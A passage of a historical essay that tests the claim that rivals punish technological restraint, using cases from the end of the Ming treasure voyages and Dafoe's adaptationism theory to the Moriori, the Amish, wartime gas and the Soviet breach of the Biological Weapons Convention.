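Ming and later writers tell this story in several ways. In a book of 1574, Liu hides the papers, and when his minister cannot find them, Liu says they should be destroyed even if they still exist. In a book of 1618, Gu Qiyuan has Liu burn them because he thought they were full of tall tales. In the official history's life of Liu, he hides the papers of Yongle's war in Vietnam, which a eunuch wanted to fight again. The writers of all three lived a century or more after the event. Gu is an especially doubtful source. The historian Lo Jung-pang, whose unpublished paper Witt summarises, suspected him of copying the dimensions of the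 treasure ships and a wrong name for Bengal from the 1597 novel.

Liu probably kept some papers from somebody, because the accounts agree on this. It is unknown whether he burned any, but doing so would have made little difference to the voyages, which had ended forty years earlier. Accounts by Ma Huan and Fei Xin survive, as do several inscriptions, a set of sailing charts and the annals from which Wade works. The story is more useful as evidence that people at court still wanted the voyages, because Liu would otherwise have had no reason to hide the papers. At the least, it suggests that later writers found such interest believable.

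### Weighing the explanations

No reliable total for the cost of the voyages survives, but it must have been very large, and Yongle was paying for them while he fought in Vietnam and Mongolia and built a new capital. Civil ministers had complained about the expense for decades, according to Wade. The fleets were just as expensive in 1410, when Yongle ignored the complaints, but the emperor who succeeded him in 1424 was unwilling to pay for them.

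Wade adds that the ministers saw the voyages as an adventure of the eunuchs, who commanded the ships and owed their position to the emperor alone. The rivalry between the two groups helps explain the ministers' hostility, but not why the voyages never resumed, because the eunuchs later regained power. In the 1440s the eunuch Wang Zhen dominated the government of Xuande's young successor, but he sent out no fleet and instead took the emperor to war against the Mongols.

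That war ended in disaster in 1449 at Tumu, north-west of Beijing, where the Mongols destroyed the Ming army and captured the emperor. Some accounts of the voyages give Tumu as a reason they ended, but the last fleet had come home sixteen years earlier. The Mongol frontier did not by itself rule out a navy either, since Yongle campaigned in the north in the same years that he sent Zheng He south. Tumu could have discouraged a revival by making it obvious where the next war would be. Yongle's move of the capital north to Beijing in 1421 had a similar effect, because every later emperor lived within a few days' ride of the Mongols.

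The repair of the Grand Canal is a weaker explanation. Grain for the northern armies had gone partly by sea, where warships protected it from pirates, and Asia Society argues that the government no longer needed those warships once it had repaired the canal. But the government switched its grain to the canal in 1415, and Zheng He made three more voyages after that. The canal removed a practical reason for keeping warships, but Yongle's reasons for sending fleets to Africa had nothing to do with grain.

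The decision lasted mainly because no rival fleet was waiting to take Zheng He's place. A minister could tell the emperor that the voyages were a waste of money, and for almost eighty years nothing happened at sea to prove him wrong. The same ministers could not have argued for abandoning the northern frontier, where a mistake could have brought a Mongol army to Beijing.

### Why Ming guns improved slowly

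Philip Hoffman's tournament model, in which weapons improve because rival rulers spend money fighting over a prize, explains the end of the voyages better than the voyages themselves. Without a challenger at sea there is no contest, so a ruler has no military reason to spend more than the minimum needed to have a fleet. Yongle still spent enormous sums on ships to gain recognition that would strengthen his claim to the throne at home. The model doesn't explain this spending unless such recognition counts as part of the prize.

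Hoffman mainly uses the model to explain why China, which invented gunpowder weapons, did not perfect them. By his count, China fought foreign wars about as often as France or England between 1500 and 1799, but nearly all of China's were against nomads from the north. Guns were of little use against fast-moving horsemen, so the emperor had good reason to spend his money elsewhere.

In the earlier numerical example, two equal rulers who fought over a prize worth 100 spent 50 between them. Suppose an emperor and a nomad leader also spend 50 fighting over the same prize, but four-fifths of the money goes on horses, bows, walls and grain for distant garrisons. That leaves 10 for guns, no more than the total spent by the two rulers who had difficulty raising money. The one-fifth share for guns is only an illustration, but it shows how a country could fight as often as Europe did and learn much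 less about guns.

Chase's explanation, reviewed in De Re Militari, is similar, but he adds that China could not maintain infantry mobile enough to counter light cavalry, so it had few troops who could have used guns well on the steppe. The reviewer objects that politics mattered more, and that nomadic raiders never threatened China as consistently as France threatened England. This is hard to accept, since nomads captured a Ming emperor in 1449, and in 1644 the Manchus, who came from beyond the same northern frontier, took over the whole country. China faced plenty of danger, but guns were poorly suited to dealing with much of it.

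The Ming did not give up guns. Wade cites an estimate that about a tenth of the troops who invaded Vietnam in 1406 had firearms. The 7,600 artisans and tradesmen whom the Ming carried off to Nanjing afterwards included gun founders, whose skills the court evidently wanted. Guns worked better from behind a wall than on the open steppe, and the defenders of Beijing used them against the Mongols a few weeks after Tumu.

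The Portuguese reached the south coast of China in the 1510s. In 1521 the Ming official Wang Hong attacked their ships at Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, and drove them off, although the Portuguese guns gave him a great deal of trouble. The next year the Ming fleet captured two ships from a second Portuguese squadron. Wang sent captured guns to the court and recommended them for the forts on the Mongol frontier. They were breech-loading swivel guns, with separate chambers that a gunner could load in advance, and Chinese workshops were soon making large numbers of them.

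By 1597 guns of this kind were so familiar that the writer Luo Maodeng gave them to Zheng He in a novel. Witt reports Tang's finding that Luo based the novel's weapons partly on a 1560 military manual and partly on cannon that had reached China only in the sixteenth century. The Ming kept adopting new weapons even though they had withdrawn from the ocean.

### What the decision cost

The clearest loss was Malacca, a port where the Ming had once kept a depot. The Portuguese captured it in 1511, seventy-eight years after the last treasure fleet came home. Its sultan, whose predecessors had prospered under Ming protection, asked China for help. The court told the Portuguese to give the city back but sent no ships to make them. This is the kind of exploitation by a rival that the insulation claim predicts.

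However, losing Malacca did the Ming little harm. The port's taxes had never gone to Beijing, and Chinese merchants could still trade there. Keeping it would have meant paying for an ocean fleet for most of a century before there was an enemy to defend it against. Portuguese traders who settled at Macau from the 1550s ended up paying rent. A Chinese fleet defeated the Dutch off the coast of Fujian in 1633, and another Chinese force expelled them from Taiwan in 1662. For two hundred years after Malacca fell, Europeans could take distant ports that China had once protected but could not dictate terms on the Chinese coast.

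The Ming copied Portuguese guns within a few years of seeing what they could do, as Diamond would expect of a state that finds its neighbour better armed. But they did not rebuild the ocean fleet, because the Portuguese threatened nothing they thought worth the expense. The Ming therefore continued to do without state voyages after losing the insulation from foreign rivals that had made this easy, though only because the court was willing to accept the loss of Malacca.

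China's nineteenth-century defeats are much harder to trace to 1433. More than four hundred years separate Zheng He's last voyage from the start of the Opium War in 1839, and by then the Qing dynasty had replaced the Ming. The historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that Chinese and European militaries were roughly level until the eighteenth century, and that China fell behind during a long peace that followed. If he is right, the decisions that mattered were made by Qing emperors who had no serious enemies left. The British also had steamships and the industry to build them, which nobody had in 1433.

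If the Ming had kept their ocean fleet after Zheng He's voyages, it might have held Malacca against the Portuguese in 1511 and given Chinese shipbuilders a reason to study Portuguese ships more closely. But the fleet would have had no rival before then, so it probably would have improved as little as Japan's matchlocks did.

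## How competitors punish restraint

The Ming court could accept the loss of Malacca, a distant port, because it hardly weakened China. A small state that fell behind its neighbours might not have survived. Selection is the process by which actors that hold back lose ground to those that do not, or disappear. Nobody has to intend it. If farmers with a better plough earn more every year, they will gradually buy their neighbours' land. Eventually few people use the old plough, although nobody who preferred it has changed his mind.

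### Dafoe's theory

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military–economic adaptationism, the theory that military and economic competition limits which technologies a society can refuse for long. He restated it in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that any group can ignore a new technology when it first appears, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. In reply to scholars who stress human choice and say that technology merely opens a door, Dafoe says that competition forces people through it.

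Dafoe was answering the social constructivists, historians and sociologists who explain technologies by the decisions of the people who made and used them. Many of them dismissed technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society, as a position nobody serious could hold. Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on the scale they studied. Those who studied a workshop or a design dispute found people making choices, while those who studied centuries found trends that no individual seemed able to change. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom explain waves by wind and others by stones thrown in. Both groups may laugh at a colleague who says the moon moves the sea, even though the moon does cause the tides.

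Whether the theory holds therefore depends mainly on scale. A village or a company may do as it likes for years, and at that level the constructivists are usually right. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, which brings it into economic competition, and a society that can support itself may still have to face an army. In his thesis, Dafoe added the environment as a constraint, since a society can win its wars and still ruin its land.

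The theory also depends on how strong the competition is. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined greatly in modern times. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really chose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe answered that the fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. This is a more modest claim, because a government that acts on such a fear may be wrong about the danger.

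Rulers can also anticipate selection and adopt a weapon because they foresee defeat without it. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory hard to check. In such cases, the archives will contain ministers arguing for the weapon but no defeat, and another historian could fairly attribute the decision to the ministers' ideology.

He therefore looked for a society that had openly resisted competitive pressure, and chose Tokugawa Japan. He repeats the story that Japan forgot how to make guns, but its gunsmiths' records contradict this. His claim that the West limited how long Japan's choices could last is more accurate for ocean-going ships and foreign trade, which the shogunate did restrict until foreign warships came.

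His other example is British electricity. Drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until the Second World War made them too expensive. The date is wrong, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid, which was running before the war. The local systems did give way to a cheaper one, but this is better evidence of economic than of military pressure.

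Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that most states rely on technology invented abroad, and that their leaders do more to speed its adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. This is the weak form of the insulation claim, in which rivals make restraint harder but not impossible. Dafoe's version is closer to the strong form, but he says only that the pressure reaches everyone "eventually". Without some idea of how long that takes, no surviving case of restraint could count against his claim.

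### Slow loss and sudden contact

Restraint can end gradually through a loss of resources or suddenly when a stronger rival arrives. The arithmetic below illustrates the difference, but nobody has measured the rates it uses for any of the historical cases.

For slow loss, suppose that some actors refuse a technology and others use it, and that the resources of each group grow at a steady rate. Let R be the resources of the restrained group, U those of the unrestrained group, and s the yearly gap between their growth rates. After t years,

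R(t)/U(t) = R(0)/U(0) × e^(−st).

If the two groups start equal, the restrained group's share of all resources after t years is e^(−st)/(1 + e^(−st)), where s is the gap between their annual growth rates. With a gap of 10% a year, that share falls from 50% to 27% in ten years. With a gap of 0.5%, the same decline takes 200 years.

For sudden contact, suppose that the restrained actor loses nothing until a stronger rival arrives, and that the yearly chance of this is h. The chance that nobody has come after t years is

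e^(−ht).

| Years | Restrained share, 10% gap | Restrained share, 2% gap | Restrained share, 0.5% gap | Chance of no contact, h = 1% | Chance of no contact, h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 45% | 49% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 27% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| 200 | about 0 | 2% | 27% | 14% | 37% |

A group that restrains itself can lose share and still grow richer. If it starts out equal to a rival and grows by 1% a year while the rival grows by 3%, its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 27% in fifty years, but it is 65% richer than when it began. The decline hurts the restrained group only if the rival can use its greater wealth against it, for example by hiring a larger army or outbidding it for land. The restrained group can also see what is happening and change course.

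An actor that faces sudden contact gets less warning. It may suffer no harm from its restraint for generations while the gap between it and the distant rival grows. If the rival's strength grows 1% a year faster for 200 years, its relative strength increases more than sevenfold. Japan had forty-five years of warnings before Perry, more than the model allows for, but the shogunate made little use of them.

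The last column also makes long restraint look less remarkable. With a yearly chance of 0.5%, more than a third of restrained societies would go 200 years without contact by luck alone. But a constant h is unrealistic, because rivals build better ships. Suppose h is 0.1% for three centuries and then 5% for forty years. The chance of having avoided contact is 74% after the first period and 10% after the second. A society could be well insulated for centuries and lose that insulation within one lifetime without changing anything itself.

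### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, come closest to this pattern. According to Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua permanently banned murder and cannibalism after seeing bloody fighting between earlier and later arrivals. His law was 24 generations old by 1835.

Ships had ended the islands' isolation by then. In 1791 a British crew landed and shot a man defending his fishing nets. The elders thought the Moriori were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting visitors. Sealers and whalers followed, and Māori who worked on their boats took news of the islands home. In late 1835 about 900 people from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed there on a British ship, the *Rodney*. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles settlements with Māori and Moriori,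 writes that the tribes had heard the islands were attractive and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance.

The *Rodney* made two trips. In Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the first party lands on 17 November and the second, of about 430 people, on 5 December. The voyage had left the newcomers weak, and the Moriori fed and nursed them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori met at a place called Te Awapātiki. The younger men wanted to fight, and argued that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and their view prevailed. (Te Ara puts the meeting at 1,000 men, which is hard to fit into a population of about 1,800.)

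The invaders killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the others. Another Te Ara count puts the initial killings at just over 200. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from European diseases, and in 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the tribe's branch on the islands, objected to the account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* and asked for changes. The committee considered it an accurate summary of facts agreed between the Moriori and the Crown, but the conquerors' descendants were not a party to that agreement. In every version, the Moriori declined to fight and lost their land.

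The Moriori had given up killing rather than a particular tool, so this is not quite technological restraint, but it tests the insulation claim better than most cases that involve a machine. The invaders chose the islands partly because they expected little resistance, which is how a rival exploits restraint. The elders kept to the law against killing even after the isolation that had made it safe was over and they knew what the newcomers intended. The case suggests that restraint can continue after insulation ends, but that restraint without insulation can be ruinous.

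Fighting might not have saved the Moriori. The invaders had muskets, and in New Zealand at that time tribes with many muskets drove out tribes with few, even those willing to fight. The Moriori's best chance was probably in the eighteen days between the two landings, when they outnumbered the newcomers about four to one, but even a victory then would not have kept other ships away.

New Zealand annexed the islands in 1842, but the Crown did nothing about the enslavement of the Moriori until the late 1850s, and a magistrate formally ended it only in 1863. In 1870 the Native Land Court, which gave great weight to conquests made before 1840, awarded over 97% of the land to the recently arrived Māori. The Moriori survived as a people, and 872 adults and 860 children are now registered with their trust.

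### The Amish

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in the United States, have been luckier in their protector. They avoid connecting their homes to the public electricity grid and do not own cars, though members may ride in a neighbour's car and many businesses run their machines on compressed air. Each local church sets its own rules and reviews them regularly. The Amish practise technological restraint more clearly than the Tokugawa or the Ming did, because they know exactly what they are refusing, some of them would like to have it, and the rules bind the people who make them. They have done so for about a century.

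Their restraint has an economic cost. Farmers with modern machinery can work more land and outbid them for it, and in many settlements most Amish men now work in carpentry, construction or small shops. The slow-loss formula would lead us to expect this. But the Amish population has grown quickly because they have large families and most of their children join the church. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024. That is about 3.4% growth a year, compared with 0.8% for the whole country. If we count people instead of money, s is about −2.6% a year and the Amish share of the population doubles about every 27 years.

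The Amish can earn less per acre than other farmers and still grow in number because nobody is allowed to take their farms by force. They refuse military service on religious grounds, and the United States has let them do other work instead. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the Social Security pension system, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make them send their children to school beyond the eighth grade. In Europe, where the Amish began, they disappeared through assimilation rather than conquest. Their last congregation there merged with the Mennonites, a related church, in 1937.

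The Amish are good evidence that a protector can insulate people who hold back from adopting technology. Their protector, the United States, has the most powerful armed forces in the world, so a country without such an ally could not simply copy them. The Amish are also some evidence against the strong form of the claim that competitors punish restraint. The law protects them from violence but not from economic competition with neighbours who use tractors, and after a century of that competition they still refuse to connect to the electric grid. Competition has changed the work they do more than it has changed their rules.

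### The Mamluks

The Mamluks, soldiers whom the state bought as slaves and trained as cavalry, ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottoman Empire conquered them in 1516 and 1517. David Ayalon's *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), the best-known explanation, argues that the Ottomans won chiefly because they had firearms, while the Mamluks clung to the bow and the horse because they thought guns beneath them. If he was right, the Mamluks are an ideal case for the insulation claim, since they could have embraced guns, declined out of pride and lost their state to a rival that had embraced them.

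Robert Irwin and other historians reject the argument that the Mamluks neglected firearms out of pride. The Mamluks used cannon in sieges from the fourteenth century, and by 1490, near the end of a war with the Ottomans, their sultan was sending soldiers with handguns to the front. By 1497 his young son and successor had a corps of black slave gunners. Cavalry did not carry handguns because nobody could reload one on a moving horse. A good archer could shoot six arrows in the time a gunner took to fire once, though archery took years of practice and a gunner could learn in a week. It made sense for the horsemen to keep their bows and for cheaper soldiers to learn to use guns.

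Pride did play some part. In February 1498 the young sultan gave the commander of the gunners the right to wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a white slave girl. Mamluk horsemen responded by killing the commander and about 50 of his 500 men, and the sultan's advisers persuaded him to stop arming black slaves. But the horsemen were defending their rank more than opposing the gun. A few months later the governor of Damascus was training his own unit of gunners, and in 1503 a new sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, sent 500 black gunners to Arabia.

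The Mamluks also had trouble getting materials. Egypt and Syria had little timber, copper or iron, and imported most of their supply from the north, through Ottomans or Europeans. An official at Aqaba sent the sultan rocks that he thought were rich in copper, but they contained almost none. In 1511 the sultan rewarded a man for finding saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, near Karak. Venice failed to send artillery that the Mamluks thought it had promised. From 1507 the Ottomans supplied the Mamluks with wood and copper for a fleet to fight the Portuguese.

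At the battle of Marj Dabiq in August 1516, the Ottomans had 300 wagons carrying cannon, with about 10,000 infantry behind them. A Venetian consul reported that the Mamluks had brought 25 or 30 cannon from Egypt. The Ottomans had learned to fight from behind chained wagons in the 1440s from Hungarian armies that used the method against them and nearly won. After Marj Dabiq, the new Mamluk sultan ordered a hundred gun wagons, but he lost the next battle, outside Cairo, in January 1517.

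The Ottomans had beaten the Safavids of Iran in the same way in 1514. The Safavids withdrew to their high plateau and ruined the countryside in the Ottomans' path. They built gun wagons on the Ottoman model and used them to defeat the Uzbeks in 1528. The Mamluks had nowhere to withdraw to and only five months between their two defeats. A state's ability to copy a rival after sudden contact may depend on how much room it has to retreat.

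The essay *Mounted Archery and Firearms* raises a more basic objection, that Ayalon never asked whether the Mamluks' archery was actually inferior to early guns. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, and Ayalon's account of the conquest is open to that criticism. The Ottomans also had more men and a better tactical system. The Mamluks were also trying to get more guns, so their case is too doubtful to count as an example of restraint that a rival punished. Their defeat shows the danger of having fewer weapons than a neighbour, but that danger is the same whether a state has refused the weapons or cannot get them.

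### The supposed Ottoman ban on printing

The Ottomans themselves may never have banned printing, though the usual story is that Bayezid II did so in the 1480s, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the empire fell behind Europe because its subjects had no printed books. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found that no such decree has come to light and that the story rests on European writers, starting with a French traveller's book published a century after the first supposed ban.

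Istanbul's early presses are hard to reconcile with a general ban on printing. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books there in the 1490s, and an Armenian press opened in 1567. In 1588 Murad III protected merchants who imported printed books in Arabic. Ibrahim Müteferrika received permission to print in Turkish only in 1727, and he printed fewer than twenty works before he died. Readers admired handwritten books, copyists could supply them, and Arabic script was expensive to set in type because most letters change shape depending on their position in a word.

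The case fails at least one test of restraint, since there may have been no decision to hold back. It may fail another, since few readers seem to have wanted printed books. Some scribes and scholars may well have opposed presses, but a lack of buyers would explain the slow start just as well, so the case should not count for or against the insulation claim.

### The church ban on crossbows

The crossbow ban, at least, certainly existed. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of bishops under Pope Innocent II, forbade the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, under threat of exclusion from the church. People who cite the ban as an early arms-control agreement often omit that it also covered ordinary bows and permitted both weapons against non-Christians. Some interpret it even more narrowly, as a rule against shooting contests or hired bowmen.

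Armies went on using crossbows, whatever the bishops meant by the prohibition. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen in France and died in 1199 of a wound from a crossbow bolt. In 1215 King John had to promise in Magna Carta to send away his foreign crossbowmen, because his barons objected to mercenaries, not to the weapon. Genoese crossbowmen fought for the French king at Crécy in 1346. The church kept the prohibition in its law, but popes and bishops allied with rulers who ignored it.

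No important ruler is known to have obeyed the ban, so it cannot show what happens to an actor that holds back among armed neighbours. It does give limited support to the weak form of the claim, since rulers who might soon face crossbows in battle were unwilling to give up their own. The support is limited because many of them may never have thought the ban applied to their wars. A prince who did take it seriously could not be sure that his enemy would, and the pope could neither inspect their armouries nor defend the one who complied. The treaties of the twentieth century tried to solve these problems.

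## Restraint between rivals in the twentieth century

The armies that fought in Europe between 1939 and 1945 had poison gas and expected their enemies to use it, but with minor exceptions they did not use it. Distance did not protect either side as it had protected Japan, since each side's aircraft could reach the other's cities. In later decades, governments that feared one another also tried to hold back from germ weapons, nuclear weapons, weather control and radioactive dust, with mixed success. If restraint required isolation from rivals, most of these efforts should have collapsed quickly.

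### Gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it before the Second World War, but the United States and Japan had not. Several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they could treat a stockpile as a way of enforcing the treaty. By 1945 the countries at war had at least half a million tons of chemical weapons left over, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That was about five times as much as all sides had used in the First World War.

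Suppose a government would gain G by using gas first, and that its enemy would retaliate with probability p and inflict a loss L. The government does better to hold back when pL > G. Nobody in the war put numbers on these quantities, but the inequality separates two easily confused explanations for why nobody used gas. Governments may have feared retaliation (a high pL), or they may have expected little from gas (a low G).

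Germany could have gained a lot by using gas in Normandy in 1944. General Hermann Ochsner, who supervised the German army's chemical weapons, wrote after the war that gas could have made whole stretches of the coast impenetrable. But the Allies controlled the air, and they had planned two raids within 48 hours of any German gas attack, each with 400 bombers carrying only gas. Even at the end of the war, 25 million Germans had no gas mask. The German army also relied more and more on horses and had too few respirators for them.

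Hitler's restraint in using gas rested partly on an overestimate of what the Allies had. In May 1943 he discussed using gas against the Soviet army with Otto Ambros, a chemist at I. G. Farben. Hitler believed that only Germany had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Von Hippel (2022) describes how Ambros persuaded him that the Allies also knew of tabun and could make more of it than Germany could. In fact, the Allies had no firm evidence of tabun until they captured some in April 1945. American censors had stopped journals from publishing research on the insecticide DDT, and Ambros may have taken the silence as a sign of secret work on nerve agents. Better German intelligence might have weakened Hitler's restraint.

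Britain also considered using gas. In July 1944 Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff that he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas" if German rockets and flying bombs seriously damaged London. They opposed the idea and he gave way. Allied planners had already rejected gas in 1943, mainly because it would have added little to the bombing of Germany, while German gas on the Normandy beaches could have been decisive.

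Both sides worried about starting a gas war by accident. Early in the German invasion, the Soviet army reportedly forbade its chemical units to lay even smoke screens, in case the Germans claimed it was gas. Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its borders so that no desperate field commander could use them, although this would have slowed its retaliation. After a British raid on Kassel in October 1943, the dead had turned such strange colours that German officials thought the British had dropped gas and began preparing a response. Doctors then found that the victims had suffocated in the fire. Two months later, German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and set fire to an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies kept for retaliation. The gas injured at least 617 servicemen, 83 of whom died.

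Comparing the occasions on which a government might have used gas helps to separate fear of retaliation from lack of interest.

| Situation | Could the enemy retaliate with gas? | Expected gain from gas | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | no | high, against unprotected troops | yes |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | hardly at all | high in some battles | yes |
| Germany in Normandy, 1944 | yes, against German cities | high | no |
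| United States against Japan, 1945 | weakly | substantial, but other weapons offered as much | no |

Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Germany did not use it against Allied soldiers but murdered Jews and other prisoners with it in its camps. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation mattered. Threats to retaliate on behalf of an ally were less reliable. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and Germany did not launch one. Roosevelt made a similar promise to China a month later, but when Japanese troops used gas near Hengyang in June 1944, two American officers inspected the casualties and the United States did not retaliate.

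American restraint in using gas against Japan is harder to attribute to fear of retaliation. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, Japan could barely retaliate, and 40% of Americans in one poll favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. However, American officers overestimated Japan's stocks and worried about Japanese gas attacks on civilians in China and Korea. Planners wanted 1,139,000 chemical bombs in the Pacific for the first month of a gas war but had only 248,000. Making more would have used up casings needed for incendiary bombs, which had caused 93,000 casualties in a single raid on Tokyo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff never seriously debated using gas first.

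SIPRI concludes that fear of retaliation was strong but that "there was little for it to constrain." Gas depended on the weather, clogged supply lines and slowed armies that wanted to move fast, and most generals disliked it and knew little about it. F. J. Brown, who studied American policy on chemical weapons, thought this failure to accept gas as a normal weapon mattered more than fear of retaliation. The Geneva Protocol probably helped indirectly, since the stigma around gas was one reason armies had prepared so little to use it.

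The threat of retaliation made restraint possible for the European powers, as distance had for Japan, and they refrained from using gas against each other for more than five years of war. This counts against the strong form of the insulation claim, but only for the use of a weapon. The same governments kept making gas, and a country that had refused to make any would have been as exposed as Ethiopia unless an ally could retaliate on its behalf.

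### A treaty without inspectors

The United States went further with biological weapons and gave them up entirely. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American programme, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, evidence submitted to the US House of Representatives, the Americans and Soviets dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, committed governments not to develop, make, stockpile or transfer biological weapons.

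At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a new and nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to start production before a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has undertaken.

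The Americans suspected much of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* reported "no reduction in Soviet offensive BW activity" after the convention took effect. Yet the United States did not restart its own offensive programme. This is the most awkward case for the strong form of the insulation claim, because the United States kept complying with the agreement despite suspecting its rival's large-scale violations.

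However, the United States was nearly insulated from a germ attack. It could answer any attack with thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need germ weapons to deter germ weapons. Leitenberg found that the Soviet bombs and spray tanks could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and he found no evidence for the germ-carrying intercontinental missiles that others had reported. The likely targets were in Europe and China. Britain was within range and still kept the treaty, but it had nuclear weapons and an American alliance. The countries that gave up germ weapons were protected mainly by the nuclear weapons they kept.

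The Soviet decision to continue its germ weapons programme does not look like a simple response to competition either. The programme had begun in 1928, when no other country had one. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army may have given Moscow an excuse to continue, because until mid-1971 they used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports of a secret American germ programme. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the reports had no effect on the decision. He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and officials of the military industries. The Soviet Union might well have cheated even if it had felt completely safe.

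Defectors exposed the cheating, including the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it publicly in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but talks on how to arrange them had collapsed by 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg gave his evidence.

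The United States kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union did not. Russia says that it has no biological weapons, and Western officials continue to doubt its compliance, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The doubt is hard to settle because making vaccines takes many of the same skills and machines as making weapons. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* also lists Iraq under Saddam Hussein among the violators, and says the treaty still has no formal system for checking compliance. The convention gave governments a rule to appeal to once they had evidence of cheating, but no way of getting that evidence.

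### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden has not fought a war since 1814, but it spent more than twenty years after 1945 working towards an atomic bomb. As a neutral country near the Soviet Union, it had obvious reasons to want one. According to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), by the end of this period Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, on 19 August 1968, and ratified it in 1970.

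Jonter attributes the decision to several pressures. More Swedes came to oppose the bomb, the needs of civilian nuclear power clashed with the wish to keep a military option open, the United States discouraged the programme, and international norms against new nuclear states grew stronger. International Policy Digest adds that cost was a concern. The women's federation of the governing Social Democrats warned that a bomb would mean cuts to social services, and some officers feared for the rest of the military budget. Sweden's options shrank gradually. For a time the government banned research on building nuclear weapons but allowed research on defending against them. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the two overlap so much that it is hard to say when the weapons work stopped.

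These reasons would have counted for little if Swedish leaders had thought a Soviet attack likely and nobody else willing to help. Many of them apparently assumed that the United States would protect Sweden although it was not a member of NATO. Cole's RAND study, *Sweden Without the Bomb*, discusses how the country achieved nuclear deterrence without nuclear weapons by this "most astonishing logic". Some analysts go further and suggest a deal in which Sweden gave up its programme in return for the American nuclear guarantee. Bergenäs reports the suggestion without endorsing it. If there was no deal, Sweden was relying on protection that the Americans had never promised, though Moscow could not be sure they would stay out.

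For over half a century Sweden has kept to its decision not to build nuclear weapons, and in 2012 it sent its remaining plutonium to the United States. The argument has reopened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Sweden's entry into NATO. Wennstrom writes in *The Spectator* that a consensus is forming for some nuclear guarantee beyond the American one, though he has called for Sweden to revive its weapons programme and may be exaggerating. Still, the timing fits the weak form of the insulation claim, because the case for a Swedish bomb has become more respectable as Swedes have become less sure of American protection.

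South Africa gave up more than Sweden did, since it had finished six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them soon after taking office in 1989, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. He justified the decision by saying that the threat had gone. Cuba had about 50,000 troops in Angola, which bordered territory that South Africa controlled, and agreed in December 1988 to withdraw them. The Soviet Union was also losing interest in southern Africa. On this account, South Africa became insulated before it gave up its weapons, which supports the insulation claim.

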